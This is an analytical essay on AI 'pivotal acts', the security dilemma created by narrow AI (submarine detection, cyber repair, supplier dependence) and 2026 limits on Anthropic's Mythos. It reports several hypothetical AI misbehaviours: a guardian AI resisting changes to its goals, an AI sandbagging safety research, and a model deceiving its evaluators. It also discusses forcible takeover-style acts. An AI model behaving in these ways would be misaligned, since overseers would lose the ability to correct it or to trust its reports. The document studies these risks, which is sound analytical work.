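Yudkowsky argues that a company that builds only a weak AI, even one as safe as a sponge, does nothing to stop other developers from building a dangerous one. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he guesses that two years after the leading project could destroy the world, five others could too.

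People can't simply halt dangerous AI development today, because others want it to continue and are about as capable as those who want it to stop. An AI that overcame that opposition would therefore have to do things its owners couldn't have worked out for themselves. Such an AI would be too capable to be safe through weakness, so its builders would have to make it safe by design and keep it so. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down if its safeguards lapse.

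His usual example is an AI that disables all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run most large AI models. He doesn't recommend this. He uses the example because it would take slightly more power than he thinks a pivotal act would need, and because nobody could mistake it for a modest policy. The AI would have to act worldwide against the wishes of the chips' owners. It couldn't practise the real act beforehand, because people would notice the first attempt. Whatever made it behave well in safe rehearsals would have to work the first time in a far more dangerous setting.

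This argument is strong when capable people oppose a forcible act, but weaker when the obstacle is a shortage of labour. DARPA's finalists were valuable because they quickly and cheaply fixed the kind of flaw that skilled programmers already knew how to fix. An AI no cleverer than its users can achieve a great deal if the job is well understood but too big for them. But more programming labour won't persuade a government to stop an AI programme that it refuses to stop.

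The political half of the dilemma is easier to accept. Christiano (2022) points out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that a lab with enough power to impose even a limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers, could also dictate a new world order, so states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be for a company to take over the world in secret. A company that tried might well lose its AI to the nearest government, which would use it for its own purposes.

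### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposes an AI that would hold back dangerous technology for 200 years and then give up its power. He argues that nobody can halt technical progress, that it is becoming cheaper and easier to do enormous damage, and that people are losing the ability to keep watch. He also thinks such a guardian would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. He sets a time limit because he doesn't want to restrict technology forever, but he calls the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary.

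The AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its makers would program it not to change its goals, not to raise its own intelligence quickly and not to do anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it. It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

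These are real limits on the AI's goals, growth and term of office, but its abilities are general. Its duties would include helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. That task is unbounded, so the AI would be a sovereign in Bostrom's scheme. The limits would also be hard for anyone else to enforce. The Nanny would resist changes to its goals, so if people decided it had misunderstood them, they would have to persuade it. Goertzel would program it to stay open-minded about whether it had misunderstood, but concedes that it might misinterpret that instruction too.

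He largely accepts the objection that all this requires a world government. Either one party installs the Nanny without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments cooperate more closely than they do now. He expects cooperation to become easier once leaders see how large the risks are.

If one party imposed a Nanny, it would upset the political order about as much as anything could. If governments agreed to it together, it might not give any of them an advantage over the others at first. But the rule against unpopular actions protects a majority of humans, so the Nanny could overrule a country of five million people if nearly everyone else approved. Such a country would want a veto, but if every country had one, any of them could use it to protect its own dangerous AI project.

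Goertzel therefore accepts that only a strong AI can do the job and that it would rule over states. He hopes the states will consent.

### Turchin's narrow version

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, written in about 2018, Alexey Turchin assumes that nobody will find a safe way to build a self-improving superintelligence, so the world needs some means of preventing one. He thinks Goertzel's Nanny is too intelligent to be a solution, because anyone who built it would face all the problems of controlling a superintelligence. He asks whether narrow AI could do the same job.

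His plan has two steps. First, a nuclear superpower, most likely through its intelligence service, would use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. No single system would be enough, so the state would combine several, such as programs for breaking codes, finding patterns in surveillance data and planning strategy, with the money, computers and weapons it already had. Second, it would use its dominance to set up "AI police", a worldwide surveillance system that finds and stops unauthorised research on advanced AI.

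Turchin puts information first because a state must know it is ahead before it can safely act on its lead. In 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, which made it harder for the United States to judge its advantage. By contrast, the British codebreakers who used Alan Turing's machines against Germany's Enigma cipher could be fairly sure of their advantage, because Germans with similar machines would have realised that their own codes were unsafe and changed to harder ones.

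Each part of this system could be strictly narrow. A codebreaking program doesn't need to be able to write poetry or run a laboratory. It is much less certain that the parts would add up to a decisive advantage. Turchin doubts that anyone could model the world well enough to play international politics like a board game without general AI, and he expects any advantage to last no more than a year. The AI police would then have to recognise dangerous research anywhere, including entirely new kinds, which is difficult for a system with little ability outside its training.

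Even if the plan worked, it would be disruptive from the start, because its first step is for one state to gain power over all the others. Turchin himself calls the plan dangerous and possibly immoral, and says he isn't recommending it. A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war. A state that succeeded could become a corrupt, totalitarian world government, and its leaders would be more likely to have nationalist aims than any interest in AI safety. He would much prefer countries to set up a committee on global risks through the United Nations, although he thinks it too would need AI police.

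Turchin holds that an AI weak enough to be safe could still stop other developers, but he gives no reason to think its owner would be less threatening than the owner of a stronger one. Each narrow program is limited in what it can do, but a state that combines enough of them can still use them against everybody.

### Many actors instead of one

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, disputes the premise that a single actor must take the decisive action. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he argues that a plan to shut down other AI projects by force does harm long before anyone carries it out.

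A company with such a plan would have to hire people who were willing to violate other companies' property. Outside institutions would distrust it, and as the team grew, its members would start to distrust each other. Once the team had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them or prepare a defence. Competitors would hear of the plan, perhaps from former employees, and would fear for their safety. Each would have more reason to take risks to build a powerful AI first.

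Critch also finds a gap in the reasoning behind the plan. He agrees that the world must not let unsafe projects continue indefinitely, but he doesn't think this means the first company with a powerful AI must stop them. Well before that point, the company will probably have developed other surprising abilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who hadn't thought them possible, who can then help with regulation. He even favours developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies don't plan to use them themselves.

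A second essay by Critch, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), separates the result from the way people reach it. He imagines an "AI immune system" that makes the whole internet much more secure and includes a network of devices that can physically shut down equipment that seems to be running an AI out of control. Building this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, and a pivotal process if many states and companies each built a part in their own territory. He thinks the process would be safer and more practical to attempt, because it could go step by step and wouldn't alarm everyone at once, but he doesn't predict that it would succeed.

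Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the essay that the immune system sounds less frightening than disabling every GPU only because it is vaguer. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. Another reader asked what the system would do if it was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China.

These questions expose a weakness in the example. Sharing the work among many governments changes who carries out the plan, but a country that doesn't want foreign-controlled switches on its computers is in much the same position whether one government insists on them or thirty do. A pivotal process is non-disruptive only to the extent that countries join it willingly. This doesn't undermine Critch's argument about intentions, because that argument concerns what companies do to each other years before any such system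 exists.

### Whether a slow process can finish in time

Other critics accept that a process would be better but doubt that it will happen soon enough. In the comments on Critch's first essay, one reader writes that most people who discuss pivotal acts imagine a world in which hardly any powerful organisation shares their concern. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help, the reader argues, if they can't get the United Nations to care. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, another reader says that the side effects of planning an act don't settle whether to plan it, because planning must be compared with the alternatives.

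Delay can also do harm that nobody gets blamed for. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, US regulators blocked some tests, which prevented harm from bad tests but caused more harm by limiting testing. Some defenders of pivotal acts fear a similar outcome with AI. They expect the most careful developers to already be slower than the others, and every extra round of consultation would use up part of a short lead.

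The length of the lead depends on how AI develops. A comment on *Boundaries, Part 2*, an essay about how people respect or violate each other's limits, quotes the view that people can gain safety a little at a time if AI improves gradually, but need drastic measures if it leaps ahead. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee a warning, though. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rests partly on the claim that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. If so, governments have to act before companies train those systems, and even governments with a well-run process can't know how long they have.

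A reader of Critch's first essay describes a trade-off between technical power and political skill. Someone with an unlimited amount of either would not need the other. Everyone else needs some of both, and the less they have of one, the more they need of the other. On this view, a plan that uses only limited AI requires more political skill.

### A false break between large and small actions

Some researchers think the concept of a pivotal act is part of the problem because it divides actions into those that save the world and those that hardly matter, although most real changes fall in between.

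Under the original definition of a pivotal act, a change that raised humanity's chances from 10 to 90 percent would qualify, but one that raised them from 50 to 51 percent would not. Yet eighty gains of one percentage point would add up to the same improvement, and people who search only for pivotal acts would overlook all of them. They would also tend to think of heroic gestures, whereas engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding many layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next.

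Christiano makes much the same objection. He thinks the search for single acts produces unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI companies ought to do. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects eight team members' personal views on Yudkowsky's list. One member said in the discussion that most of them thought the world was unlikely to need a discrete action by a small group to change its course.

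The defenders reply that small improvements are enough only if they eventually end the danger or keep reducing it. If the chance of catastrophe falls to 1 percent a year and stays there, the chance over a century is still about 63 percent. Protective layers also help only against threats that have to pass through them. An AI, or a person using one, could look for a route that nobody has guarded, and the layers on other routes would make no difference.

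This is a good reason to ask how any set of modest measures would end the danger, but not to think that a single action must end it.

### What modest uses could do

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest account of the alternative in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He wants people to use AI labour wherever it helps them build AI safely, judge its risks or hold back its development. The resulting improvements could come from many actions by different people and systems, and he calls their combined result a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

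He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps researchers build more capable AI, which then helps them more. In the other, AI that people can safely use helps them make the next generation safe too. His plan works if the safety loop stays ahead of the capability loop or helps people slow it down.

The best time for this would be what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, when AIs are good enough to help a great deal but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions against it. He accepts that this period might be very short or might not exist. It wouldn't exist if AIs became useful for safety only when they were already too dangerous, which is Yudkowsky's view.

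Prolonging the sweet spot would also require restraint from every leading developer, because any of them could end it by building something stronger. The modest approach therefore still depends on some kind of agreement among developers, though agreeing to wait for a time is easier than agreeing to stop for good.

#### Safety research

Using AI for safety research could help later developers avoid building dangerous AI. If researchers found a cheap, reliable way to make advanced AI safe, a company that reached the same capability a year later could adopt it, and nobody would have to stop that company.

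*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong review of Yudkowsky's list, argues that developers can train models for particular kinds of safety work, such as studying the inner workings of other models or catching models that cheat on their tasks. It notes that when companies spend more on training one skill, that skill improves much faster than the rest.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, disagreed in the comments. He thinks specialised training can push a model only slightly ahead of the general frontier, and that large improvements come from making models better at everything. He also wrote that models were much better at programming than at the conceptual side of safety research, because programming is easier to check and more profitable.

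Another commenter replied that automated safety research had already produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research. The commenter cited one system that discovered new ways to attack language models and another that worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Such experiments often need little computing, so an automated researcher can try many ideas for the same money. Habryka's side answered that neither result was central to making a superintelligence safe.

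The comparison also covers only published work, and companies have good reasons to keep their best methods for improving AI secret. But the examples show AI doing useful safety research without world-changing power. They also show that such research isn't always harmless, because someone can use a new method of attacking language models in a real attack.

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that much work on making AI follow its users' wishes speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He sees the basic danger as the power that advanced AI gives people, whether or not the AI obeys them. If he's right, safety research could prevent AIs from escaping control and still leave later developers with something very dangerous.

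Carlsmith worries more about whether people can trust the research. They may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, and an AI that wanted power might deliberately do worse at safety work than at other work. Christiano is more hopeful, since in most fields checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. That advantage shrinks if checking takes months and competitors won't wait.

#### Software defence

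Defensive uses pose a different challenge to the first premise, since they are meant to keep a dangerous AI from doing much if someone builds one. A commenter on Critch's first essay asks why a safe leading project would have to shut the others down when it could help to develop vaccines, strengthen defences and deter attacks.

An AI that repairs software fits this approach well. If it fixed enough of the world's software, an escaped AI would find it harder to break into other computers and copy itself there. It can work on one program at a time, and each repair is useful even if nobody completes the rest. Carlsmith thinks AI could in principle transform overall security if it could prove enough code free of flaws.

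But repaired software doesn't protect people against a new disease, and defenders have to cover every important route because an attacker needs only one. Better security may also upset arrangements between states. Carlsmith notes that some proposals for preventing a dangerous lead in AI rely on each country being able to sabotage the others' projects through cyberattacks.

#### Verification

If AI helped states check on each other well enough, no single actor would have to stop everyone else. Several governments could each restrain their own companies and confirm that the others were doing the same. Carlsmith suggests that AI could help people design monitoring built into chips, plan inspections that reveal little beyond what an agreement covers, and negotiate terms that suit both sides.

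An AI that only checked whether a data centre was following agreed rules could be quite narrow. Inspectors couldn't use it to shut the data centre down, so governments would still have to decide how to respond to violations. Carlsmith's list of ways to hold back AI development ranges from monitoring to offensive cyber operations and, at the extreme, military enforcement, which he calls one of the scariest uses of AI for safety. Somewhere along that list the AI stops being modest and the fourth premise applies again, because a system that can shut down any forbidden project can also coerce the country it belongs to.

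#### Forecasting

Forecasting also works by helping many actors restrain themselves. A government that knew roughly when a dangerous capability would arrive could prepare for it, and companies might agree to pause if they all expected the same thing. Carlsmith points out that developers can train and test forecasting systems fairly easily because events soon show whether a prediction was right. Such a system could advise thousands of people without controlling anything.

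The forecasts that matter most here are harder to test. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* imagines capability rising steadily while the danger stays near zero for several generations and then climbs suddenly. Evaluators would correctly report that their safety methods worked on each early model. A forecaster who had learned from those reports would have a nearly perfect record until the first model that could deceive the evaluators. By the time anyone discovered the forecaster's mistake, the developer might already have used that model to train its successors.

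## Would a narrow AI built for peaceful or defensive work still shift power between states?

An AI that forecasts events or repairs software can make its owner's neighbours less safe, even though it attacks no one and its owner may only want to be safer. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and they studied it in navies, forts and missiles long before anyone applied it to AI.

### The security dilemma

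In his classic paper *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. A person who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states can rarely protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain once needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and a navy that large could also raid foreign coasts and cut off other countries' trade. German leaders had reason to worry about it even if British ministers meant no harm, because a later government might have different intentions.

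How bad the problem gets depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If it costs less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces, states can probably avoid an arms race. If armies do better by waiting than by striking first, a crisis is less likely to turn into a war. European leaders in 1914 believed that whoever moved first would win quickly, and they learned they were wrong only after the war had begun, when trenches and machine guns stopped their attacks.

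It also depends on whether anyone can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Jervis thinks many weapons are hard to classify, but some plainly suit one purpose better than the other. Tanks can lead an invasion or stop one, while forts can't be moved into another country. He thinks Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, went too far in saying that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at".

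Combining the two variables gives four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states can often live with it |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, with some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks that for most of history defence has had the advantage but has been hard to tell apart from offence. Europe before 1914 came close to the situation where offence has the advantage and the two are still hard to tell apart. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, adds that a strong advantage for defence makes it harder for peaceful states to prove their intentions, because every state then has reason to buy defensive weapons, whatever it intends. A government that built only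 defensive AI could have the same difficulty proving its intentions.

### Telling repair from attack

It is hard to tell an AI that repairs software from one that attacks it, because both have to find flaws. Whether the system is defensive depends on what its owner does with those flaws, which another government can't see from outside. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe similarly argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to separate them. Anthropic's classifiers separate repair from attack to some extent, but a foreign government would have to take the company's word for how they work.

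Whether AI favours attack or defence in software is less clear. Repair can be cheap, as DARPA's contest showed, and everyone who runs a program can use the same patch. But people have to install the patch, and an attacker may need only one machine whose owner hasn't. A government that has stored up secret exploits will also lose them if a rival runs a good repair AI over its own networks, so in a crisis the government has a reason to use them first. Jervis makes the same point about bombers and missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground. Software therefore belongs in the top row of the table, and the column depends largely on how quickly people install patches.

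### Exposing hidden nuclear forces

A country with nuclear weapons deters a nuclear attack mainly by being able to retaliate after one. Missile submarines suit this because an enemy can't easily find them. Jervis counted their missiles as defensive, since they are of little use for destroying other submarines. Anti-submarine warfare, the work of finding and sinking submarines, threatens this ability to retaliate. Jervis suggested that a state content with the status quo could give it up, but he saw that states might refuse because they need the research to learn how well their own submarines can hide, and may need to sink other kinds of submarine that attack their shipping.

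AI for ocean research also gives other states reason to worry, because software that picks whale calls and small earthquakes out of background noise might help detect submarines. Jervis observes that a new transport route worries neighbouring states more if it has no commercial value. By the same reasoning, a real scientific use ought to reassure them, but it would also give a navy cover for work on submarine detection.

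*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better detection could make war more likely. If the paper is right, AI-based intelligence could make missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and an enemy could then consider destroying them with far less risk of retaliation. Nuclear powers would have to assume that they might lose their weapons, so they would keep those weapons closer to immediate launch and treat more ambiguous signs as the start of an attack.

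China has the most openly ambitious plan for such detection. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) describes a network of seabed observatories, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, with AI to combine their data. He takes the involvement of Zhejiang University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a sign that the network is still at the research stage. He thinks AI is unlikely to make the whole ocean transparent, because communication under water is difficult, but he calls the programme a clear threat to American undersea superiority over time. Erickson (2026) describes Chinese detection as increasingly layered inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands off China's coast, and much more limited beyond it.

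Researchers disagree about how much AI could improve the detection of submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection, and that it does so gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) argues that the technologies for finding submarines can also help to protect them, and expects protection to improve faster than the threat. Warming seas may also make submarines harder to find, since according to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

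By contrast, *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warns that hiding missile submarines may become impossible. David Stupples, an engineering professor at City St George's, thinks AI is already making the ocean transparent to machines, and Asia Times reports that he expects the change by the mid-2030s.

OpenAI uses a thought experiment to challenge the sceptics' timetable. If AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field will have made a century of progress at the old pace, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines will not yet have made its first deployment. A forecast for "the coming decades" would then be much less reassuring, although faster research wouldn't change how sound travels through water.

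### Four submarines at sea

Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea, and a rival's ocean-research AI can find each of them with probability p. If the searches are independent, the AI finds all four with probability p⁴, and at least one stays hidden with probability 1 − p⁴.

The chance that at least one of the four submarines stays hidden is 99.99 percent at p = 0.1 and still about 34 percent at p = 0.9. Asia Times cites the analysts Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal on claims in Chinese articles that an enemy submarine's chance of survival can be cut to 5 percent. If that means p = 0.95, the chance that at least one stays hidden is about 19 percent. Black and Kaushal point out that a system this effective would need several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the target submarines.

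The searches may not be independent. If all four submarines have the same noisy pump and the AI learns to recognise it, the AI may find either all of them or none. The chance that at least one stays hidden then falls to 1 − p:

| Chance of finding each submarine | At least one hidden, independent searches | At least one hidden, all found or none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 93.75% | 50% |
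| 0.9 | 34% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 5% |

The opposite can happen too. If the rival has only enough sensors to watch three of the four patrol areas, it may find any given submarine three times in four but never find all of them at once.

Uncertainty about how well the AI works also raises the risk. Suppose the submarines' owner thinks there is a nine in ten chance that p is only 0.1 and a one in ten chance that it is 0.95. The chance of losing all four hiding places is then about 8 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case in which the AI works very well. Putting the average p of 0.185 into the formula would give only about 0.1 percent. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that uncertainty about what rivals can do is more dangerous than the capability itself.

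To succeed, a first strike would have to locate all four submarines at the same time, track them until the weapons arrived, and destroy them. A submarine moving at 10 knots covers five nautical miles in half an hour. If the attacker had a 90 percent chance of finding each submarine (p = 0.9), the chance that at least one survived would be 34 percent if it destroyed every submarine it found, and 57 percent if it had a 90 percent chance of destroying each one it found. Most large nuclear powers also have land-based missiles, some on mobile launchers, and bombers that can stay in the air.

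In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that no AI could make such a plan reliable. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal, against a defender who can use decoys and move at random. He also relays a colleague's suggestion that countries worried about their missile submarines being tracked at sea could put them in large lakes.

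These are good reasons for an attacker to hold back, but the defender has to worry at a much lower value of p. An attacker who wants to be 99 percent sure of finding all four submarines needs p to be at least 0.9975. A defender who will accept no more than a 1 percent chance of all four being found has to worry once p passes about 0.32. Between those figures, an AI that isn't good enough to justify an attack can still make the defender build more submarines, change their patrols or put other missiles on alert. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike.

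### A shield that looked like a weapon

Missile defence shows how a protective system can alarm a rival even when it works poorly. When two countries are at peace because each could destroy the other's cities, a country that can protect its cities by intercepting warheads has less reason to hold back. Jervis calls this a reversal of common sense, because under nuclear deterrence the offensive weapons are the ones that provide defence.

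A missile shield can shift power between states even if it can't stop a full attack. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and its rival destroys 90 of them in a surprise attack. If the rival has a shield that can stop ten missiles, it could stop all the survivors, even though the shield would have been almost useless against the original 100. Concerns like this were one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in a 1972 treaty. Some arms-control specialists opposed shields for cities but supported them for missile bases, because protecting a base helps a country to retaliate without making it safe from retaliation.

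The United States later withdrew from the treaty. Fearon writes that Russian worries about the withdrawal and about American missile defence appear to have contributed to new weapons that such a shield can't stop. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a reported range of 10,000 nautical miles, according to Horowitz. No country has come near a perfect missile shield, and Fearon thinks the engineering obstacles to one are even worse than those to a disarming strike, but the partial American shield still seems to have influenced what Russia built.

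An AI that fixed nearly every security flaw in one country's networks would act like a missile shield, because that country could launch cyberattacks with little fear of cyber retaliation. Other governments would also find the AI harder to assess than a missile shield. They can count interceptors and watch launch sites, but they would have to guess how well the AI worked.

### Cyber operations

A lead in repairing software could become military power. The leading country would secure its own networks and also learn of flaws in the programs its rivals use. In a war, it could exploit those flaws to disrupt its rivals' communications, radar or supplies while its own forces worked normally. Fearon thinks such a one-sided advantage could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least for a time, though he doesn't know whether it is realistic.

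The first steps are already within reach, since general models such as Claude Opus 5 can find and exploit flaws. There is much less evidence for the last step. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers cyber operations the most plausible area for AI to far outperform people, but notes that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society. Russia has had a strong incentive to try this in Ukraine. Weisiger also argues that AI has no reliable way into systems that their owners keep physically separate from other networks.

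Most cyber damage is also temporary, so an attacker would have to follow up quickly with troops or missiles. And if both sides have strong AI, neither can be sure that the other hasn't already broken into its systems. Fearon suggests that this could make war slightly less likely, since commanders who don't trust their own equipment have less reason to start one.

Weisiger wrote in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The record in Ukraine mostly shows what skilled people could do in the time they had, and AI makes their kind of labour much cheaper. This weakens his point about separated networks less, because that point doesn't depend on the cost of labour.

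### Faster industry and science

An AI could also shift power without any obvious military use. If it designed better batteries and cheaper factory robots, the country that had it would grow faster, could afford larger armed forces and would apply some of the same research to weapons. If the AI also sped up AI research, the country's lead would help it build better AI and get further ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that countries that fell behind might find it practically impossible to catch up while such growth lasted, and that the resulting technology could undermine both nuclear and conventional deterrents.

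The size of the effect depends on how quickly one country's economy outgrows another's. If one economy grows by 4 percent a year and its rival's by 2 percent, the first grows by about a fifth relative to the second in ten years, which leaves the rival plenty of time to adapt. If the first grows by 12 percent a year instead, it becomes about two and a half times as large relative to the second over the same period.

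AI can speed up some kinds of work almost at once. Fearon points out that solving a well-defined problem can quickly lead to a new drug or vaccine. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm, however, still needs factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, includes economic growth among five ways advanced AI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. It stresses that a country would still have to turn its technical lead into wealth and influence, and that AI would have to do the work more cheaply than the alternatives.

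Nuclear weapons weaken the link between wealth and conquest. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon concludes that even enormous AI-driven growth would not let one nuclear power conquer another. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and unless they have a strong ally, relative wealth still matters for them much as it did before 1945. A peaceful industrial AI could therefore frighten a smaller neighbour even if it left the great powers' deterrents intact.

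### Dependence on a foreign supplier

A country can lose power by relying on a foreign supplier's AI, even if the AI works only for the country's benefit. Suppose its hospitals, ports and electricity companies use a foreign model to repair their software, and let their own security teams shrink because the model does better work. The supplier or its government can then threaten to withdraw the service during a dispute. Either may also learn of flaws in the country's systems before the country does.

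The threat works because the customer needs the AI, so better performance strengthens the supplier's position. Limiting what the AI can do would not remove this leverage. Even a system that could only repair software would give it to its supplier.

Jervis describes an older form of the problem, in which countries that depend on others for essential supplies try to secure them for wartime, sometimes by seizing the source. He partly explains Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War this way. With AI, a government is more likely to pay for its own models, chips and data centres, or to strengthen ties with a supplier it trusts.

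So far there is more evidence that governments see this leverage than that anyone has used it to coerce another state. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests making access to advanced chips and large cloud computers conditional on safety rules, with remote deactivation as a possible penalty. His purpose is good, but a customer would have to consider who might control deactivation in ten years. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) notes that the United States presents European reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, and that European companies with strong commercial ties may not accept this view. Max also argues that technical interdependence can worsen a security dilemma when countries have no institutions for managing it.

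Customers can protect themselves fairly easily against being cut off if they can download the system. The DARPA finalists' systems are open source, so a country that uses one could keep running it, though without updates, if the United States withdrew access. A threat to cut customers off would also be weaker if there were several competing suppliers or if the supplier feared losing foreign customers.

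### Why the military effects may be modest

The strongest sceptical arguments hold even if AI succeeds. Weisiger supposes that a country builds AGI and argues that better and faster decisions would help it less than people expect, because commanders try to be unpredictable. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors still loses about a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was brilliant, but if the French and British had recognised the plan sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble.

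The advantage from speed is also limited. In Ukraine both sides answered drones with jamming and simple netting. Any machine that gives one army a large advantage becomes the other army's main target, so the first army has to keep replacing it, and how quickly its factories can build replacements limits what the AI can achieve. Winning battles may also not be enough to achieve a state's political aims. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

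*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) compares AGI with electricity and the first digital computers. In this view, AGI has military effects only when someone builds it into equipment or infrastructure, and it adds to older technologies more often than it replaces them. *AGI is not a milestone* similarly argues that countries take decades to absorb a new technology. Armed forces have to rewrite their procedures, retrain people and test the equipment, and their opponents can prepare in the meantime.

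The argument from slow adoption is stronger for AI that would reorganise a whole army than for a narrow system that improves equipment already in service. A navy can run new sonar software on ships it already has, without first rethinking how it fights. Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, reports that the US Navy tried AI-powered sonar during that year's Rim of the Pacific exercise.

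The sceptics argue convincingly that the first country with a very capable AI could not quickly dominate a nuclear rival, but they make a weaker case that its AI would be non-disruptive. Fearon expects threatened states to respond with decoys, redesigned forces and new ways of delivering nuclear weapons, and he acknowledges that these responses may be expensive and dangerous. If a well-informed government makes changes on that scale because of an AI, the AI has changed that government's strategy, even if the changes work and nobody gains a lasting advantage.

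Leaders' beliefs about AI also matter. Weisiger thinks military AI will be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. They may well accept them, because governments keep their best evidence secret and companies have reason to promote their products.

### What each side would expect to see

If AI is exposing nuclear forces, countries will probably start to change how they protect them. They might keep more submarines at sea, move patrols closer to home, restrict the sharing of ocean data or rely more on missiles ready for quick launch. If the sceptics are right, detection ranges will increase slowly, quieter submarines and decoys will keep pace, and navies will go on ordering missile submarines they expect to use for decades.

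The US Navy's first step fits either view. It is looking for ways to disrupt AI-enabled surveillance of nuclear facilities and to reduce the sounds, chemicals and other traces that submarines leave, according to Military Times' *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* (2026). A change of strategy would require a further step, such as moving the submarines or changing their alert rules.

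If narrow AI greatly shifts power through cyber operations, one country's networks should become much harder to enter while its rivals' stay exposed, and attacks should then cripple a military operation for long enough to decide its outcome. Sceptics would expect security fixes to spread across borders and most attacks to cause delays that armies can work around.

Economic evidence will take longer to collect. A large shift in power would widen the gap in growth and weapons production between countries with similar access to capital and skilled workers. If the sceptics are right, countries that adopt AI well will gain gradually, including some that never built a leading model. Dependence on foreign suppliers may be easier to observe. Governments that fear it will pay more for domestic systems that perform worse. Others will buy the best foreign model, as many already do with other software.

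## Who set the limits on the most capable AI models of 2026?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter late on a Friday afternoon. That night, the company switched off two of its best models for all customers, foreign and American.

Anthropic and Trump administration officials set nearly all the limits that mattered on the most capable AI models in 2026, using access lists, contracts and letters. Courts reviewed some of their decisions months later, and legislatures had little to do with any of them. The limits covered who could use the models and for what purposes, while Claude Mythos itself remained a general-purpose model.

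### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its restricted release of Mythos Preview to defenders on 7 April under the name Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the chip designer Nvidia, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. About 50 organisations had access at first. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

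It chose partners whose software runs on very many machines, so that one repair would protect many people. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

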